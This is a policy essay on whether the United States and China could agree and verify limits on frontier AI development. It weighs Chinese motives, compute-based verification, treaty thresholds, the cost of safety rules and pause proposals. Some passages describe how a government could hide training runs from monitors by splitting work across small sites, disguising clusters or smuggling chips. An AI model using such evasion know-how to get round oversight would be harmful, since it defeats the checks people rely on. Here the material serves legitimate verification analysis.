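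The same mixture appears in China's technical standards. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements increasingly built into generative AI standards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that key parts of Beijing's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". China also has no independent regulator to insist on a different approach. SCSP points out that the ministries that promote AI and the agencies that police it all answer to the same Party leadership.

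This is a good reason not to copy Chinese rules, but it doesn't mean Beijing would tolerate an AI that nobody controls. If the Party fears losing control of information, it has even more reason to fear an AI that ignores its orders. Chen also warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, which gives China an interest in limits on American developers. The lack of independent regulators matters more to whether China would keep a deal. Baidu's experience suggests that the Party can stop a company quickly when it wants to. But no Chinese agency could stop the Party from breaking its own promise, so outsiders would have to check compliance.

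Others read China's appeals as a bid for influence. The German broadcaster DW (2026) described Xi's speech as part of an effort to lead the setting of global AI standards and challenge American dominance. Xi gave that reading some support when he celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses. But governments often want both prestige and safety, and a country that presents itself as the champion of AI governance has more to lose if others catch it breaking a deal. The better test is whether Beijing will give up more for the role than courses and conferences require, for example by opening a data centre to foreigners.

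Beijing suspects that the proposed limits are a trap to keep China behind. SCSP reports that when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Even China's safety framework lists foreign export controls among the risks of AI, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

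The suspicion has some basis. Amodei's January essay included a plan to deny China chips, and an official in Beijing who had also read it could reasonably conclude that the slowdown was meant to preserve the American lead. Before the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. So sceptics are right that Beijing has rejected the best-known American proposal.

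The plan Beijing rejected, though, would have had the democracies set the standards first and China join later. Washington has not offered equal caps with equal inspections, so Beijing has neither accepted nor refused them. Some influential people in China see a need for a common approach. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said that AI capable of improving itself would require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for all the world". Tang does not speak for the government, but he said this even though he could lose his company if Beijing accepted a cap.

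### Could China cheat?

China's record on agreements with the United States gives little reason to trust it. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but the agreement included no inspections. The security firm FireEye saw Chinese intrusions fall sharply, though the fall had started about a year before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

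Verification can matter more than a government's character. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provides for no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it let American inspectors in and destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. China has also let international inspectors into its chemical plants since joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

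Hardware is the easiest part of AI to check. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, and only a few companies in the world can make them. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which is in the range of recent large models. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips would finish the run in about a month and draw some 140 megawatts, enough for around 100,000 American homes. Satellites, power records and chip sales would help reveal a site like that. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would draw only about 1.4 megawatts, which could pass for an ordinary factory's power use, but the same run would take nearly eight years.

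China's dependence on foreign chips makes a deal easier to verify for now. Chinese developers still do much of their frontier training on Nvidia hardware accessed through partners abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), and Washington can monitor data centres in other countries more easily than those in China. That advantage will shrink as Huawei builds large systems at home, such as the 8,192-chip cluster it showed in Shanghai in July. Export controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide any smuggled chips. A deal that made declared chips legal would weaken that reason.

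Other activities are much easier to hide. A few researchers can find a more efficient training method without using many chips. A developer can split a training run across several small sites, pass it off as ordinary commercial work, or copy a stolen model. Inspectors would have to examine a cluster's chips or the work running on them to learn what it is doing, and neither government would welcome that in a military data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identified six largely independent methods of checking, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, but warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

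The most detailed recent treaty proposal assumes that the parties will not trust each other. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, and monitor runs above a hundredth of that limit. They would also register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and move it to a monitored site. The registration threshold is so low because 16 H100s could reach the training limit in about five years.

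The low cap is easier to break in secret. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips that would need eight years for a frontier-sized run could exceed this cap in a month. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than spotting large buildings. They would also ban some research, since better methods would let a cheater do more with fewer chips. That ban is the hardest part of the plan to verify.

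A limit can hold between governments that distrust each other if each expects to lose by cheating. Let *G* be what a government would gain from an undetected breach, *L* what it would lose if caught, and *p* the chance of being caught in time. The government should expect to lose by cheating when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which means *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need to catch more than half of all breaches. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90 percent.

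In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner made an objection to AI treaties that amounts to saying *G* is too large. He argued that so much would depend on a lead of a few months that each side would be tempted to break out of any agreement and would fear that the other was about to. He therefore expected arms control to be extremely unstable once superintelligence was close. On his assumptions, even a very good inspection system might not deter cheating. He was writing before Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement, but his objection applies to their plan too.

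How much a country would gain by cheating depends partly on how far it still had to go to reach a decisive capability. If the cap were set well below superintelligence, a government that broke it would need time to get there, and a rival that discovered the breach within weeks could resume its own work or cut off chips before the lead became permanent. If both countries waited to agree until superintelligence was a few months away, the same inspectors might be too slow. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore much stronger against a late agreement than against an early one. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but concede that further advances in AI could undermine it.

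## Are American safety rules futile unless China matches them?

Even if Beijing never signs any limit, an American rule could still be worth having, depending on how long the American lead is and how much of it the rule would use up. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing that America can't slow down because China won't. Thompson adds that many people around the AI industry begin by admitting they are not China experts, then defend a strategy that rests on a view of China.

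### Ask first, and keep the chips

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes weekly reports on AI, disputes the assumption that China won't slow down. In a recurring section called "Pick Up the Phone", he complains that Americans declare a deal with China impossible before anyone has proposed one. The record since 2024 partly supports him, since Beijing accepted both the sentence on nuclear weapons and the incident channel in talks with Washington. But both required little of Beijing, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a request for larger concessions.

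Mowshowitz's May 2025 argument for safety work does not depend on China's response. He argued that more work on security and on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) would not slow American AI "at anything like current margins" and would help it compete. Businesses and armies will not rely on a system they cannot trust, and better security stops rivals from stealing models. He also expected that if legislators did nothing now, they would write worse rules in a hurry after an accident.

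This applies only to modest measures, as Mowshowitz acknowledged. He conceded that heavy European-style regulation would threaten the lead, and he hoped the United States would one day invest so much in safety that being safer would mean going slower. By 2026, in Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he was discussing why modest prudence may not be enough. Critics who suspect that the first modest rules will lead to burdensome ones are therefore right about what some of the rules' supporters want.

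Mowshowitz was harshest about people who oppose safety rules in the name of the race while helping to sell America's best chips abroad. The Trump administration had just scrapped Biden's "diffusion rule", which controlled chip sales around the world, and he expected many of the chips bound for Malaysia and the Gulf states to end up serving China. Sacks thought winning meant getting the world to build on American technology, and that almost 200 pages of export rules got in the way. Mowshowitz replied that customers can easily swap one AI model for another, so market share won today may not last, whereas whoever holds the chips can train the strongest models. They disagreed about what the race is for. If it is a race to superintelligence, selling the chips does far more damage than testing the models. Sacks's position is consistent if the goal is to win customers, but safety tests on a few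 frontier models hardly threaten that goal.

Some of Mowshowitz's readers objected from the other side. One asked why anybody worried about superintelligence would teach Washington to race better when that makes cooperation harder. The objection has some force because export controls helped to stall the Geneva talks, and a government that follows both parts of his advice has to talk to Beijing while withholding what Beijing most wants to discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) still values the American lead, and warned in *AI #197*, published on 3 December, that new AI capabilities like the latest advances in code-breaking could have terrifying consequences if American companies were not well ahead.

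### What the rules cost

Scott Alexander put a price on safety rules in late 2025, in the Astral Codex Ten essay on the race with China. He had in mind California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. These would make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help to make biological weapons, and tell the government if they could. His estimate runs as follows:

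1. Two nonprofits that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million.
2. Training the next flagship model would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. At the lower figure, the tests add one part in a thousand.
3. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent.
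4. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent.
5. America had about ten times China's computing power. If training costs 2 percent more, it can train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of ten times.

Alexander equated the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each equal percentage increase in computing power adds the same number of days to the lead, a 2 percent loss shortens the lead by log 1.02 / log 10, or about 0.9 percent, which is three to six days. If he was wrong by a factor of ten and the rules added 20 percent rather than 2, the loss would be one to two months.

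He then compared this with chip exports, using projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if smuggling stopped, ten times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, Sacks among them, favoured looser export controls. Supporters of the sales say access to American chips discourages China from making its own. Alexander thinks Beijing would buy the chips and keep building its own chip industry. Washington has since relaxed some controls, but Parrack still put the American advantage in computing power at nine to one in October 2026.

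Krishnan (2025), in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepted most of Alexander's points but rejected the conclusion. Krishnan argued that a rule's budget is a poor measure of how much it slows a company, because people who must coordinate with compliance staff try fewer things each month. Around 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks the department strains the business by far more than 2.5 percent. Rules also accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the 2001 attacks.

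Alexander answered in the comments that he had already multiplied the cost of testing by ten to cover this friction, and that adding more would count it twice. Krishnan replied that friction limits how fast an organisation can move, and that Alexander was wrong to treat it as an added cost.

Neither Alexander nor Krishnan had measured it. Alexander's multiplier came from conversations with people at the companies. Krishnan offered no figure for the strain at Facebook, and he granted that the lawyers prevent enough harm to be worth having. Much depends on how a legislature designs the rule. The cost behaves like a tax if a separate team tests a finished model while its developers start on the next one, but Krishnan's worry is justified if developers need approval before each experiment. The bills Alexander priced are mostly of the first kind. A reader of Krishnan's post also noted that the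 leading companies already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, which would make the laws cheap for those companies but limit how much safety the laws add.

Alexander thought the rules might even help America in the race with China. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would expose smugglers. Krishnan doubted that the theft reporting would help, since companies already guard models worth billions and Chinese progress does not seem to depend mainly on stealing them. Alexander also thought a cost of 1 or 2 percent was trivial compared with even a modest chance of preventing a catastrophe, but Krishnan was not convinced that these particular rules would make a catastrophe less likely.

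### Who wants to stop alone?

A pause would set America back far more than tests would, but Alexander argues that hardly anyone proposes a unilateral one. In his satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a pause negotiated with China, and an opponent keeps answering that America would be mad to pause alone. The supporter would welcome other objections, such as that China might refuse or cheat, and describes a plan that tries to address them. Both countries would build the means to monitor each other's data centres, agree in advance on a red line that would trigger the pause, and set conditions for ending it. People could keep using existing models during the pause.

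Alexander backs this up with quotations from the campaign group Pause AI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher David Krueger. All three want China included in a pause, so the objection to pausing alone does not apply to their proposals. The dialogue is less fair to someone who opposes a bill, since any restriction Congress passes is unilateral until a treaty follows.

At least one prominent proposal would also stop development before any deal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development "as soon as possible", partly to show Beijing that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

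Lifland agrees with the sceptics that a domestic slowdown alone cannot be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is nowhere near that long. The sceptics conclude that America should not slow down, while Lifland concludes that it should try very hard for a deal. But talks take time, which makes Lifland's order of events risky. Biden and Xi needed up to a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, and a pause that long could use up the whole lead before there was a deal to sign.

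### Days against months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models.

The "but China" argument is weak against a law that requires a week of testing before each release, if developers can work on the next model in the meantime. Every release then comes out seven days later, but the research behind it does not slow down. The public lead falls from 90 days to 83 and stays there, however many models follow.

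The "but China" argument is much stronger against the rule that Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026, which would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this rule as the fourth of Amodei's five principles for legislation, and *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment.

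This delay slows the research but doesn't stop it, because the company can keep using its older model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets the company back *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days. For example, if the model would speed research up by half, *s* is 1.5 and a 90-day wait sets the company back 30 days. The company loses time again when it waits to use the next model. The table shows how the lost time adds up if each new model speeds research up by half and China does not wait.

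| Rule | Delay from one model | Delay after three models |
|---|---|---|
| One week of testing before release | 7 days | 7 days |
| 14-day wait | 5 days | 14 days |
| 60-day wait | 20 days | 60 days |
| 90-day wait | 30 days | 90 days |

The 90-day wait would use up the entire lead after three models, or after two if each model doubled the speed of research. The wait would shrink the lead most when AI is accelerating research fastest, which is also when Amodei most wants it to apply.

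These figures are rough. Raschka compared public models, and companies in both countries may have better ones in-house. Raschka's figure also leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's strongest, so the true gap could be shorter. The wait would reduce the American lead less if it applied only to large jumps in ability, or if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, because a slower leader would give them less to copy.

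Parrack offers a broader reason to think America can wait. On this view, America's main advantage is having nine times China's computing power. This matters more as AI takes over research, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and so could make up lost time. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies compete with one another. If five companies split the American share equally, each would still have 1.8 times China's total, but that is a much smaller advantage. So far, too, a similar advantage in computing power has produced a lead of about three months in public models, not the one to two years that Alexander's conversion implies. Chips may give America more time once AI does most of the research, but Washington would be relying on that before seeing it happen.

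A rule can also slow developers too little to do much good. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait per generation of models amounts to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes six further generations, over which the waits would total only 84 days. Anthropic is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A week of testing can still be valuable if it catches a dangerous model before release. But a rule meant to gain time has to slow developers down, so the more it achieves, the more it matters whether China does the same.

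### Is China in the same race?

All of this assumes that China would use the time to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story. If he is right, a few months' delay would give away much less than people who make the "but China" argument suppose, because China is pursuing a different goal.

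The podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) similarly describes American developers as pursuing superintelligence, while China applies AI to practical problems such as labour shortages. Alexander likewise describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind on models and winning by putting AI into factories, robots and drones. He also cites rumours that Beijing was pressing its companies to use Chinese chips even when better foreign ones were available, which would be an odd choice for a government that expected superintelligence within five years. Krishnan sees the same policy as a sign that Beijing will accept losses now to be stronger later.

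The evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes mainly from the companies. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and Krishnan counts Alibaba among the believers. Tang Jie of Zhipu talks about self-improving AI. The 2026 edition of China's official safety framework also covers it, but as a danger rather than a goal. Krishnan adds that the Communist Party has often moved money very quickly into whatever it considers strategic, so its indifference in 2025 would be a poor guide to its behaviour after an American breakthrough.

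A country three months behind the leader in AI could reach superintelligence soon after it, even without aiming to. China's intentions would matter much more during a long American pause, because Chinese companies would have nobody to follow and the Party would have to decide whether to let them continue alone.
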